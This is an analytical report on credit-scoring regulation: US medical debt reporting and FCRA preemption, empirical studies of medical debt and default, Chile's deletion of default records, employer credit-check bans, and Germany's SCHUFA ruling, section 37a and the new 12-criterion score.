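The judgment has some limits as a precedent. It comes from a single trial court, the government did not defend the rule, and the formal question was whether a settlement was "fair, adequate, and reasonable". But the judge answered the defenders' arguments one by one and adopted the conclusions as the court's own holdings. His reading of the lenders' provision seems the more natural one. However, that provision refers to a coding provision about a provider's name, address and telephone number, so one could argue that the exception covers little more than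 those details.

After the Texas judgment, an agency is on weak ground when it forbids something the FCRA expressly allows, so a new medical debt rule is very unlikely unless Congress acts. The judgment does not settle whether a regulator could bring data brokers under the Act, because the CFPB's abandoned data broker rule interpreted broad definitions such as "consumer report" and did not contradict an explicit permission.

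### State bans and the dispute over preemption

States had meanwhile passed their own laws. Colorado's ban took effect in August 2023 and New York's in December. By November 2025, 15 states prohibited the reporting of medical debt, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025). Mullins, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, notes that many of these laws regulate users of credit reports, or the contracts that health care providers sign with others, rather than credit bureaus.

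Whether the states had the power to do this depends on a clause that Congress added to the FCRA in 1996 and made permanent in 2003. It bars states from imposing any requirement or prohibition "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" certain sections of the Act, and briefly describes each one. It describes section 1681c as "relating to information contained in consumer reports", but the section covers only a few topics: how long negative items may stay on file, the coding of medical providers' details, certain debts of veterans, and some items that a report must include.

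On the narrow reading, the clause displaces only state laws on those few topics, and states may regulate the other contents of a credit report. The CFPB took this view in July 2022 and named medical debt as one area open to the states. On the broad reading, the description defines the subject, so the clause displaces any state law about what a credit report may contain. The CFPB switched to this view on 28 October 2025, in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws*.

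The CFPB now argues that the narrow reading makes the words "relating to information contained in consumer reports" redundant. It also relies on the debates of 1996 and 2003, in which members of Congress said they wanted national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules. But redundancy is a problem for the CFPB's reading too, because Congress could have stopped states from regulating any information in credit reports without mentioning section 1681c. The debates support the CFPB better, although they show a general wish for uniformity and do not prove that Congress considered subjects on which the Act had no rule.

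The new interpretation isn't binding. The CFPB states that agencies have no special authority on preemption (when federal law overrides state law) and that parties can take such disputes to court. Fierce Healthcare's *Trump administration undercuts state bans on medical debt in consumer credit reports* reports that the interpretation will probably still play a part in lawsuits.

Courts have so far disagreed about whether the FCRA overrides state limits on reporting medical debt. Maine restricted the reporting of medical debts that were less than 180 days old or had been paid in full (Courthouse News). The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge held that the FCRA overrode the law. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed this decision, holding that the FCRA overrides state laws only on the specific issues that Congress addressed in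 section 1681c (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The trial court then upheld Maine's law for everyone except veterans (Orrick, 2024).

Two federal judges in Texas have taken the opposite view. In the 2025 case, Jordan remarked that a state law stopping bureaus from reporting coded medical debt would conflict with the FCRA, although no state law was before him. On 10 August 2026 a judge in the Northern District of Texas held that the FCRA preempted Texas's restriction on reporting certain medical debts, and permanently barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. Williams & Connolly (2026), the law firm that won the case for CDIA, says the court accepted its main argument.

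Colorado's ban also faces a lawsuit, which ACA International, a trade association of debt collectors, filed soon after the CFPB published its interpretation. The association's law firm, Brownstein, argues that Colorado forbids what the FCRA expressly allows. ACA International's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in April, describes the legislature as "clouded by fervor". In September 2026 the National Consumer Law Center, in *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*, still called preemption a critical question.

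For now, the strength of a state ban depends on the state. Maine has a favourable ruling from an appeals court, which the trial courts in its region must follow. The Texas rulings come from trial courts and do not bind judges elsewhere, but the industry can use them as a model for challenging other states' bans. Laws that limit what lenders may consider are probably safer from preemption than laws that limit what bureaus may report, because the preemption clause refers to the contents of reports and not to the weight lenders give each entry.

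### Does medical debt predict default?

The CFPB justified its rule partly by arguing that medical debt is a poor predictor of whether someone will repay a loan. Its own study of deletions between 2012 and 2020 suggested that borrowers would gain a good deal. People's scores rose by an average of 25 points in the first quarter after their last medical collection disappeared, and 18 months later their credit had grown by 3%. But these people may also have differed from others in other ways. The CFPB noted that they were more likely to be applying for a mortgage at the time, and some had probably worked to clean up their files.

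Duarte and colleagues made a better comparison using the $500 threshold that the bureaus chose in 2023. Someone with a $490 hospital bill is much like someone with a $510 bill, but the bureaus deleted only the first bill. If people just below the threshold did better afterwards, the deletion is the likely reason. The researchers had credit files for 272,490 people with at least one medical collection in 2022. They checked that people on the two sides of the threshold did not differ in age, income or sex, or in their credit records before 2023.

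The deletion reduced the number of medical collections per person in 2024 by 0.30, or 61%. The researchers could not detect any other effect. People below the line did not detectably borrow more, open more accounts, pay more reliably or use fewer payday loans in 2024 or 2025. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 5% in total balances, but not a rise of up to about 18% in new accounts.

The result is less sweeping than it looks for two reasons. First, the study measured credit scores with VantageScore, which had already stopped counting medical debt, so it could not have detected a direct rise in scores, and its evidence on borrowing matters more. Second, people in the sample had an average of 3.5 debts in collections, only 1.6 of them small medical debts, and removing one bad mark does not help much if others remain. Among people with only medical collections, the study found slightly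 lower use of credit limits, but this result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

They then asked why lenders had not reacted. They trained a machine-learning model on the 2019 files of more than 2.4 million people to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on an account in 2020 or 2021. The model had 48 inputs, four of which described medical collections. They trained it again without the small medical debts, and a third time without any medical debts. They held out 10% of the people to test each version.

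All three versions predicted default almost equally well. The full model scored 0.561 on a measure that combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its default predictions that are correct, and removing all the medical inputs raised the score by 0.001. A more traditional scorecard gave similar results. Medical debt predicts default on its own, but adding the standard contents of a credit file removed 60–80% of that link. People who fail to pay a hospital often have late payments elsewhere, and those are already in the model's data.

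In another test, removing the small medical debts changed the predicted risk by more than 2 percentage points for about 10% of people. If the debts carried real information, the people whose predicted risk fell should have had more of these debts than those whose risk rose. But the two groups looked nearly identical, and both had lower incomes and lower scores than people whose predictions barely changed. Removing a column of random numbers had almost the same effect. Removing the age of people's accounts, which does help to predict default, produced two groups that differed clearly in the length of their credit history.

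So medical debt mostly added noise to the scores of poorer people with short credit files, raising some and lowering others. Deleting it would make these scores a little less arbitrary and cost lenders almost nothing, but few people would gain new credit. The main reservation is that these findings cover the pandemic, when lenders and the government gave borrowers unusual relief, which may have weakened the link between a credit file and default.

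### A trial of paying off the debt

A person still owes a debt after it is deleted from their credit file. Kluender and colleagues tested the effects of cancelling medical debt in two randomized experiments with the charity RIP Medical Debt, now called Undue Medical Debt. Between 2018 and 2020 the charity bought and forgave debts with a face value of $169 million, owed by 83,401 people.

| | Hospital debt | Collector debt |
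|---|---|---|
| Age of the debt | about one year | several years in collection |
| Price per dollar of debt | 5.5 cents | under 1 cent |
| People whose debt the charity forgave | 14,377 | 69,024 |
| Average amount forgiven | $1,321 | $2,167 |
| People in the comparison group | 61,496 | 68,014 |

A random draw decided whose debts the charity bought, so any later difference between the groups should be due to the debt relief. The researchers tracked people's credit reports for at least a year and surveyed 2,888 people in the hospital experiment about their health and finances.

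On average, relief did not reduce the number of overdue accounts, improve access to credit or improve mental health. Depression was 3.2 percentage points more common among those who got relief, though this difference could be due to chance. They also became slightly less likely to pay their other medical bills. The share with another bill sent to collections rose by 1.1 points from 16.2%. Recipients may have expected more forgiveness, or misunderstood how much the charity had cancelled.

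The exception is the most useful result for credit scoring. Partway through the second experiment, the debt collector stopped reporting medical debts to the bureaus, so the researchers could look separately at people whose debts would have appeared on their credit reports without relief. For them, relief raised scores by 3.4 points on average, and by 13.8 points if they had no other debts in collections. Their credit limits rose by about $340, or 15%. Having the debt on their reports seems to have limited people's credit somewhat. Owing the money made little difference to their finances, probably because few of them would ever have paid it.

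The gain of 13.8 points seems at odds with the finding that medical debt has almost no predictive value. Duarte and colleagues think the older scoring models explain it. These models add all collections together, and the total predicts default because unpaid credit cards and loans do. They therefore penalize a hospital bill as much as an unpaid loan, so removing it raises the score even if the bill did not help predict default. On this account, the problem was how the models grouped their inputs, and their designers could fix it without any law, as VantageScore did.

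### Which score the lender uses

A better model helps borrowers only if lenders use it. Suppose someone has a clean credit file except for a $900 hospital bill in collections. The bill does not affect her current VantageScore, but it lowers her FICO 8 score. Whether she gets a cheaper loan depends on which score the lender buys.

The change has been slow in mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of US home loans, kept requiring older FICO versions long after newer models had reduced the weight of medical debt. According to Sinnock (2026), their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was opening VantageScore to all lenders in September 2026. VantageScore had stopped counting medical debt more than three years earlier. Fannie Mae's automated underwriting software already disregarded medical collections in its own risk assessment,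 but the older credit score reported alongside it could still reflect them.

In National Consumers League's *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026), an October letter to Congress, several consumer groups object to the switch because the three credit bureaus own VantageScore. They accuse the bureaus of cutting its price to about $1 at the same time to drive out competitors, and they want Congress to bar Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from relying on a bureau-owned score. A borrower with an old hospital bill would probably still be better off with VantageScore, at least until FICO also drops medical debt.

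### Chile's deletion of default records

The US deletions of medical debt cost other borrowers little because the deleted entries did little to predict default. Past defaults on ordinary loans are much more predictive, so deleting them forces lenders to spread the cost of expected defaults across borrowers.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants with short credit histories, 200 have defaulted before. Of those 200, 20% will default again, compared with 5% of the other 800. If lenders recover nothing from defaulters and have no other costs, they break even by charging 25% interest to the first group and 5.3% to the second. If a law deletes the records of past defaults, lenders can't tell the groups apart. The overall default rate is 8%, so everyone is charged 8.7%. The 200 past defaulters save over 16 percentage points, and the other 800 pay about 3.4 points more. Total borrowing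 may rise or fall, depending on how strongly each group reacts to its new rate.

In 2012 a new Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues studied the effects in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), using records of all bank borrowers in the country and the deleted entries. They used machine learning to predict what each person would cost a lender, once with the default records and once without. The difference between the two predictions showed who stood to gain or lose from the deletion. They then compared how these people's borrowing changed after the law with the change among people whose two predictions were nearly the same.

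Poorer people with short borrowing histories gained the most if they had defaulted before and lost the most if they had not. Lenders knew little else about them, so the default record had been the main way to tell the two groups apart. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people whose predicted cost fell and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted cost rose. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because people whose predicted cost rose accounted for much more of the lending. The researchers also estimated, under several assumptions about how banks set prices, that the law made borrowers and lenders worse off overall.

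A legislator might still accept such a trade-off to give people a second chance. But in Chile, most of the loss fell on poor people who had paid all their debts. Wealthy borrowers lost little, because banks could still judge them by their long records.

The contrast with US medical debt helps to predict the effects of other input rules. If the deleted data separated good risks from bad ones better than anything left in the file, lenders fall back on group averages or on cruder signals such as income or length of credit history. They have no reason to do this if the data was mostly noise or if other inputs already carry the same information. When other inputs do carry it, they act as proxies for the deleted data, so a ban does little for the people it is meant to help.

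### Employers and credit checks

The FCRA lets employers obtain credit reports on job applicants with the applicants' consent. During the 2010s about a dozen states restricted the practice, usually with exceptions for some jobs, such as those that involve handling money. Supporters argued that people can hardly repay debts that keep them out of work, and that Black applicants, who have lower credit scores on average, suffer most from credit checks.

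Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, compared states and types of jobs with and without bans, before and after the laws took effect. They found that the bans instead made Black applicants less likely to find work, and made those who did find it more likely to lose the job soon afterwards. Their preferred explanation is that employers' other tools, such as interviews, give less reliable information about Black applicants than about white ones, so losing the credit report hurts Black applicants more.

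This can happen without any hostility from the employer. Suppose an employer rates applicants on a scale where the average is 50, and hires anyone it estimates at 60 or above. An applicant scores 80 in the interview. If the employer has learned to trust interviews enough to move its estimate halfway from the average to the interview score, it estimates 65 and hires the applicant. If it trusts interviews with members of another group less, and moves only a quarter of the way, it estimates 57.5 for an applicant from that group with the same score and rejects them. A clean credit report could have raised that estimate above 60. Once a ban removes the report, the employer relies more on the average, and strong applicants from the second group lose the most.

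*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that the bans raised the chances of finding a job by about a quarter among unemployed people whose households had recently had trouble paying their bills, the group most likely to have bad credit.

The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, because they concern different groups. A ban can help people with bad credit, who no longer have to show it, while hurting Black applicants with good credit, who can no longer use it to overcome an employer's doubts. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how well credit reports predict job performance. If they predict it poorly, employers lose nothing useful under a ban, and other applicants should not be harmed. The evidence that they predict it is thin, which favours the bans, but the higher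 rate of job losses among newly hired Black workers suggests that at least some employers had been learning something from the reports.

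## SCHUFA: a credit score treated as an automated decision

Chile's law and the US limits on medical debt changed what lenders could see. In Germany, the main dispute has been over who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

SCHUFA, a private credit bureau founded in 1927, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all adults in Germany. Around 11,000 companies can query its records, including banks, online shops, phone companies and energy suppliers, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a guide for the consumer finance site Biallo. Landlords commonly ask for a SCHUFA report too. Someone with a low score may pay more for a loan, fail to get a phone contract or have to pay online shops in advance.

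### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Automated processing includes profiling, which uses personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their health or finances. The EU Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

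Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, a company may automate the decision if (a) automation is necessary for a contract with the person, (b) EU or national law allows it and sets suitable safeguards, or (c) the person has explicitly consented.

Paragraph 3 sets minimum safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. The person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under exception (b), the law that allows the decision must provide the safeguards.

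Paragraph 4 generally keeps sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion, out of automated decisions, even those that fall under an exception. To use such data, a company needs explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest, plus safeguards.

Under other articles of the GDPR, a company that makes automated decisions must give people meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. This duty applies only to companies that make such decisions, which gave SCHUFA a simple defence.

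### The judgment of December 2023

Case C-634/21 began when a lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete what she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, so she sued it in Wiesbaden. The court there asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

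On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Calculating the probability that someone will pay is profiling. The effect on the person was also serious, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

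The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman who was refused could ask the lender to explain the logic, but the lender would know only the score it had bought. SCHUFA knew the formula but would owe her no explanation, because it had made no decision. Under the judgment, the duties also fall on SCHUFA, the only one of the two companies able to explain the score.

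The ruling also made a token human signature less useful for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. A bank whose clerk signs every refusal below a cut-off is still drawing strongly on the score. In a later case about an Austrian company, the Court of Justice dealt with how much a bureau must explain and what it may keep as a trade secret.

SCHUFA now needed one of the three exceptions for every score that its customers relied on heavily. The obvious candidate was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which regulated scoring, but the Court of Justice seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law.

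### When is a score decisive?

The judgment left open how heavily a company must rely on a score for it to count as an automated decision. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), a position paper from the federation of German consumer organisations, points out that the rules for making and explaining a score depend on what another company later does with it. Consumers cannot see how a phone company or bank uses scores, so they cannot know which rights they have against the bureau. A regional court in Bamberg found that banks in particular are largely guided by SCHUFA's score, but it was deciding one consumer's case.

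The answer can depend on how one counts. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them from people with low scores. It refuses 95 of those 100. It also refuses 200 of the other 900, mostly because their income is too low.

Low scores then account for at most 95 of 295 refusals, or about a third, so the bank could argue that the score is only one factor among several. But 95% of applicants with low scores were refused, so for them the score was close to decisive. The Wiesbaden court's finding about banks also concerned applicants with low scores, so the judgment seems to support assessing the score's role by what happens to them. A bank could still reply that many of these applicants also had low incomes and would have been refused anyway.

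Banks have a better argument here than most of SCHUFA's other customers, because they usually check income and spending and apply their own criteria. An online shop deciding within seconds whether to let someone pay by invoice has little to go on besides the score and its own records.

### Section 37a: the forbidden inputs

The previous German government proposed a new scoring rule in 2024, but the bill lapsed when the coalition collapsed. The next government revived the idea, and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026. The section replaced section 31 and took effect on 20 November. It is part of the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which mainly implements an EU directive on consumer credit.

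Section 37a uses exception (b) of Article 22. It lifts the ban on automated decisions for two kinds of score: predictions of someone's behaviour that a company uses to decide about a contract with them, and credit bureaus' scores of a person's ability and willingness to pay that take account of debts. The exception applies only if nobody has used any of the following data to produce the score:

- sensitive data as the GDPR defines it, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions
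- the person's age, sex or name
- personal data from their use of social networks
- information about payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

The legal affairs committee explained the choices in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It considered account payments especially sensitive because they reveal so much about how a person lives. The old section 31 had allowed address data as long as a score did not rest exclusively on it. The committee thought this took too little account of the risk of discrimination and was easy to get around. In principle, a bureau could have given the address 99% of the weight and something else 1%.

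Companies may not score children under this exception, and they may not use the score for any other purpose. They must also be able to show, using a scientifically recognized statistical method, that the data are relevant to the prediction. This modest testing duty comes from section 31. Like the one in Regulation B, it does not cover unequal results, which fall under the AI Act in the EU.

A further rule limits which unpaid debts a bureau may count. A debt qualifies if a court has confirmed it, if the debtor has acknowledged it, or if it was established in insolvency proceedings without the debtor disputing it. An undisputed debt also qualifies if the creditor has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks ago, and has warned the debtor that a bureau might take the debt into account. Finally, a debt qualifies if the arrears are serious enough to let the creditor end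 the contract at once and the creditor has given the same warning. Someone who disputes a wrong bill can therefore usually keep it out of the score until a court has ruled.

### Section 37a: explanation and review

On request, the company that produces the score must tell the person:

- which of their data and which criteria it used
- how heavily it weighted the criteria that affected the score most
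- how meaningful their particular score is
- which scores it has produced and who received them

It has to keep the necessary information for a year, so that it cannot defeat a request by having already deleted the data.

The committee suggests that companies could use a Gini coefficient and a comparison with other parts of the population to explain how meaningful a score is. In credit scoring, the Gini coefficient measures how well a model ranks people who default below people who pay. It is 0 if the ranking is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. The coefficient would help journalists and researchers compare bureaus, but it describes the model as a whole, so a person with an unusual history could have a badly wrong score even from a model with a high coefficient.

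The person can also contest the decision, put their case and have a human decide. According to the committee, these rights apply against each company for the decisions it makes itself. So someone who thinks her score is wrong can go to the bureau, but to get a new decision on her loan as well, she must go to the lender.

The committee's cost estimate suggests that the reviews will be brief. It assumes that people make 8 million requests a year to credit bureaus, that 5% of these requests return a report that is not fully positive, and that people contest 5% of those reports, which comes to 20,000 challenges. Each one takes 15 minutes at €34 an hour, including finding the data and writing the reply, for a total of €170,000 a year. Fifteen minutes may be enough to notice that a debt belongs to someone else, but it is too short to judge whether the score weights a whole criterion too heavily.

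The committee also expected the section to affect only about a dozen companies. That figure fits the credit bureaus, but the text covers any score that predicts a person's behaviour and is used to decide on a contract with them. This would include scores that a large online shop calculates for itself.

### What the German authorities decided

Six days after section 37a took effect, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities published a joint decision on its scope, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026). They hold that the section works directly only as an exception to Article 22 and does not ban any input as such. A company that uses address data loses this exception, which matters only if it is making an automated decision and has no other exception to rely on.

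Article 22 of the GDPR lets member states add exceptions, but the GDPR itself lists the legal grounds for using personal data, in Article 6. As the authorities understand the judgment of December 2023, a German law that also specified which data companies may lawfully process would conflict with EU law.

Scores that fall outside Article 22 still need a legal ground. Many companies rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the person they score. The authorities say this weighing should take account of the reasoning behind the forbidden inputs and the rules on unpaid debts, whether or not the score serves an automated decision. They also say that companies relying on a contract or a legal obligation must consider the lists when they check whether they need the data.

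Suppose a furniture shop buys a score based partly on addresses, and an employee weighs it along with the customer's past orders before allowing payment by invoice. Article 22 probably does not cover the shop, so section 37a would not forbid the score. But if a regulator investigated, the shop would have to explain why its interest in using addresses outweighs a risk that the legislature found serious enough to bar addresses from automated scoring. This is a weaker protection than a ban, and the outcome could vary from case to case.

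A company can also avoid the lists by relying on one of Article 22's other exceptions, such as consent. In the committee, the opposition party AfD argued that the long section has little effect because people who want a loan on better terms will simply consent to the use of the forbidden data. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a lender that refused to deal with anyone who withheld it would be taking a legal risk. The AfD's argument is stronger for borrowers who expect to benefit from extra data, such as people with high incomes and few past loans.

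### Industry and consumer objections

Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected to a draft of the section in February. It argued that a total ban on address data would make it harder to fight fraud, because fraudsters use certain addresses, such as large housing blocks, unusually often. Age and sex can also help reveal that someone is using a stolen identity. More generally, it argued that removing statistically relevant data makes decisions worse unless other data make up for the loss, and that this does not protect consumers. It wanted to keep the old rule, which banned only scores based exclusively on addresses.

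The committee's report answers much of the fraud argument by stating that other anti-fraud measures, such as online shops' automatic address checks, fall outside section 37a. The accuracy argument is harder to settle. Chile's experience suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on whether the remaining data carry the same information as the deleted data, and Bitkom did not estimate how much worse predictions would become.

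Bitkom also complained that the section reaches beyond credit bureaus, although the 2023 judgment concerned only scores that a bureau sells to others. Bitkom seems to have read the text correctly, but the wider reach may not be a fault, since a shop's own score can shut a customer out just as a bureau's can.

In its 2025 paper, the consumer federation vzbv went further and asked for a legal presumption that bureaus' scores are decisive. A company that used scores only as a minor factor would have to show this to the bureau before receiving one. The section does not include this presumption, so people still have to find out, perhaps in court, whether Article 22 covers their score.

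The federation did better on inputs. It had argued that scoring people by their address can give someone who always pays on time a bad score because their neighbours don't. It also warned that inputs unrelated to payment encourage pointless changes in behaviour. If moving house lowers the score, people may avoid moving but pay their bills no more punctually.

### Health and social-network data in credit checks

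The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive sets narrower limits that apply whether or not a score is decisive. Germany has put them into section 30 of the same data protection law. Lenders and credit brokers may not process sensitive data, including health data, or personal data from social networks that might be in a credit bureau's database. Lenders that break this rule can be fined. The directive also brings "buy now, pay later" credit within consumer credit law.

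The human review duty in section 30 is broader than the one in Article 22, which covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Under section 30, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the credit check *includes* automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the check and its logic clearly, listen to the borrower, and review both the check and the decision. For these loans, the question of when a score is decisive therefore matters less to the lender's duties.

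Section 30 also provides part of what a US adverse action notice does. A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a bureau's information must immediately tell the person this, along with what information it received, which database it came from and which categories of data it took into account. A bureau must notify people within 30 days when it records arrears on a consumer loan. Consumer organisations had asked for a notice whenever a bad score leads a company to refuse someone a contract. Under the current rules, a phone company that turns down a customer has no such duty.

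The limits on health data don't cover every way an old illness can affect credit, because a lender can ask about it on a form instead of using a credit bureau's database. In a resolution adopted with the new law, the Bundestag noted that people who have recovered from cancer must still disclose it when they apply for insurance or credit, and often pay more or get refused. It asked the government to draft a law that would end this duty after a medically justified period. France, Belgium and several other countries have such laws, which usually end the duty after ten years, or five for people who were ill early in life.

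### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, while Germany was still working on section 37a, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would have listed the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Data protection authorities currently read that exception narrowly, so a company that could reasonably have people make the decisions has trouble claiming that automation is necessary.

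The change might have undone much of section 37a, which adds a German exception to Article 22 and leaves the others as they are. If lenders could easily use the contract exception, they would have little reason to meet section 37a's conditions, including its list of forbidden inputs.

In early 2026 the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, removed the change from its draft. Both the Council and the European Parliament must agree to any amendment. The German authorities' decision of 26 November 2026 still applies the existing wording.

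### The rebuilt score

SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data points (PwC Legal), and consumers earn a published number of points for each. Scores range from 100 to 999, and higher is better. According to SCHUFA, consumers and companies see the same score for the first time.

The example below applies the published points to a woman who has had the same bank account for over 20 years and the same credit card for over 15. She has never borrowed money or defaulted on a bill. After 20 years at one address, she moves to another city.

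| Criterion | Possible points | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 69 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 94 | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 117 | 117 |
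| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 99 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 | 61 |
| Record of past instalment loans | 0–19 | 9 | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | **934** | **840** |

Her score of 934 is the highest that anyone without a loan or guarantee can get. A repaid instalment loan would add 10 points and a mortgage 55. After the move she is still in the top band, which begins at 776 (Expatica, a website for foreigners in Germany). If four shops check her credit over the following year because she wants to pay by invoice, she loses another 99 points and drops to 741.

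The points also show how SCHUFA weighs a default against ordinary behaviour. A person who has just settled a default gets 100 points for that criterion instead of 264. According to SCHUFA, the figure rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two, and SCHUFA deletes the entry after three. Someone who settled a default two years ago therefore still loses 112 points, slightly fewer than the 117 that a person loses by applying for accounts or credit cards three times in a year. SCHUFA counts applications within 28 days of each other only once. Someone with an unpaid default gets no score, and the company making the inquiry learns only that there is a default.

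These choices are not necessarily mistakes. A series of account applications may be a sign of money trouble, and a default from years ago may reveal little about a person's current finances. But anyone can now see the choices and ask SCHUFA to justify them, which was impossible with the old score. The woman can also work out what would change her score, as Citron and Pasquale wanted for US borrowers.

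### Age and addresses

SCHUFA has said that its score does not use age, sex, origin or name. But three criteria, worth up to 244 of the 999 points, depend on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card or an address. Few 22-year-olds can have had a credit card for more than four years, and the full 81 points for that criterion require 15 years. These lengths of time are a proxy for age, and section 37a forbids using age itself but not proxies for it.

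The time someone has lived at an address is a more immediate problem. SCHUFA awards no points for the first seven months, 63 in the tenth year and 94 from the twentieth, because it says people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to have payment difficulties. It published this scale before the ban on address data took effect. A bureau could argue that the ban concerns where people live, since the fear was that scores would penalize poor neighbourhoods, and that length of stay reveals nothing about the neighbourhood.

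The opposite reading seems to fit the law better. The committee wrote that using address data under section 37a is inadmissible without exception, and a bureau can calculate the length of a stay only from address data. If this reading prevails, SCHUFA would have to drop the criterion from any score that relies on the section, and would probably have to recalculate the points for the other criteria.

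### Why SCHUFA changed its score

SCHUFA says it changed the score because its previous generation of scores dated from 2016, and people had since taken out more small loans and used more comparison websites. Inquiries made up about 40% of the weight in the old bank score and make up around 20% in the new one (SCHUFA). In the table, the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points. SCHUFA also says people now want transparency and control over their data. It does not mention the Court of Justice or section 37a among its reasons.

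SCHUFA began a transparency campaign in 2022, more than a year before the judgment, which suggests that public pressure came first. In October 2022 it launched an online simulator that let people see how certain factors affected a score, partly in response to a report on consumer-friendly scoring (The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022)). The plan to replace more than 50 scores with a single score based on 10 to 15 factors was part of the same campaign, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*.

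SCHUFA was also under legal pressure by then, because the Wiesbaden court had sent its questions to the Court of Justice in 2021. SCHUFA could foresee that it might have to explain its scores, and a table of 12 criteria is much easier to explain than 250 data points. The judgment probably made the change more urgent. Section 37a is a less likely cause, because the 2024 bill already contained a ban on address data, and a company designing its score around that bill would be unlikely to have given 94 points to the time someone has spent at an address.

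### Complaints about the new score

Consumer advice centres soon received complaints. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses case reports from March to May 2026. The centres select striking cases for such reports, so the reports give an idea of what can go wrong but cannot show how common a problem is.

Some people reported that their rating had fallen from "outstanding" to "good" or "acceptable" without any change in their finances. One man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts received a score of 695. This is possible because none of the 12 criteria in the table measures income or savings. Others objected to losing points for switching banks to avoid fees. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks.

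Several of the complaints concern explanation and correction more than the score itself. One person wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had no answer a month later. Another wanted to correct the recorded age of his address and learned that he would have to pay for an official certificate. Some who asked why their score had fallen received only general information about the method. A published table helps little if SCHUFA has the wrong data and the person can't find out where it came from.

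Falling scores alone don't show that the new score is worse. Any new model raises some people's scores and lowers others', even if it predicts defaults as well as the old one, and people whose scores rose don't go to an advice centre about it. The old and new numbers are also not directly comparable, so a former 98.5% does not correspond to 985 points.

SCHUFA has answered similar criticism in general terms. It says that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "outstanding", that a score can improve quickly, and that the length of someone's stay or bank contract is not the only factor. It says it is also working on a solution for people who switch contracts. The two-thirds figure suggests that the age-related criteria don't shut out most young people, but it doesn't show whether those with lower scores default more often.

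### Accuracy, and which score lenders use

People can use the published points to check how SCHUFA calculated their score, but not how well the score predicts default. SCHUFA states that short stays at an address are associated with payment difficulties, but its explanation of that criterion gives no default rates. A report summarized by the research news service idw warns that scores based on average behaviour can misjudge individuals and disadvantage people who differ from the average. To test this for the new score, researchers would need default rates for each score band, broken down by age and by whether people had recently moved. If 22-year-olds with 650 points defaulted less often than 50-year-olds with the same score, the score would overstate the younger group's relative risk. Section 37a gives people a right to information about their own score, but it does not require bureaus to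 publish such comparisons.

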